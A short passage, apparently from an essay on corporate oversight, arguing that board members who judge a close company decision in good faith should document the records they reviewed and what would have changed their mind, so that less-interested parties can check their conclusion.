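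Board members and employees can often reach a firmer verdict than outsiders because they can read the drafts, test logs and objections. But they are also more likely to share the company's interest in a reassuring answer. A board member who concludes that a close judgment was made in good faith should therefore write down which records they read and what finding would have changed their mind, so that somebody with less at stake can check the conclusion.
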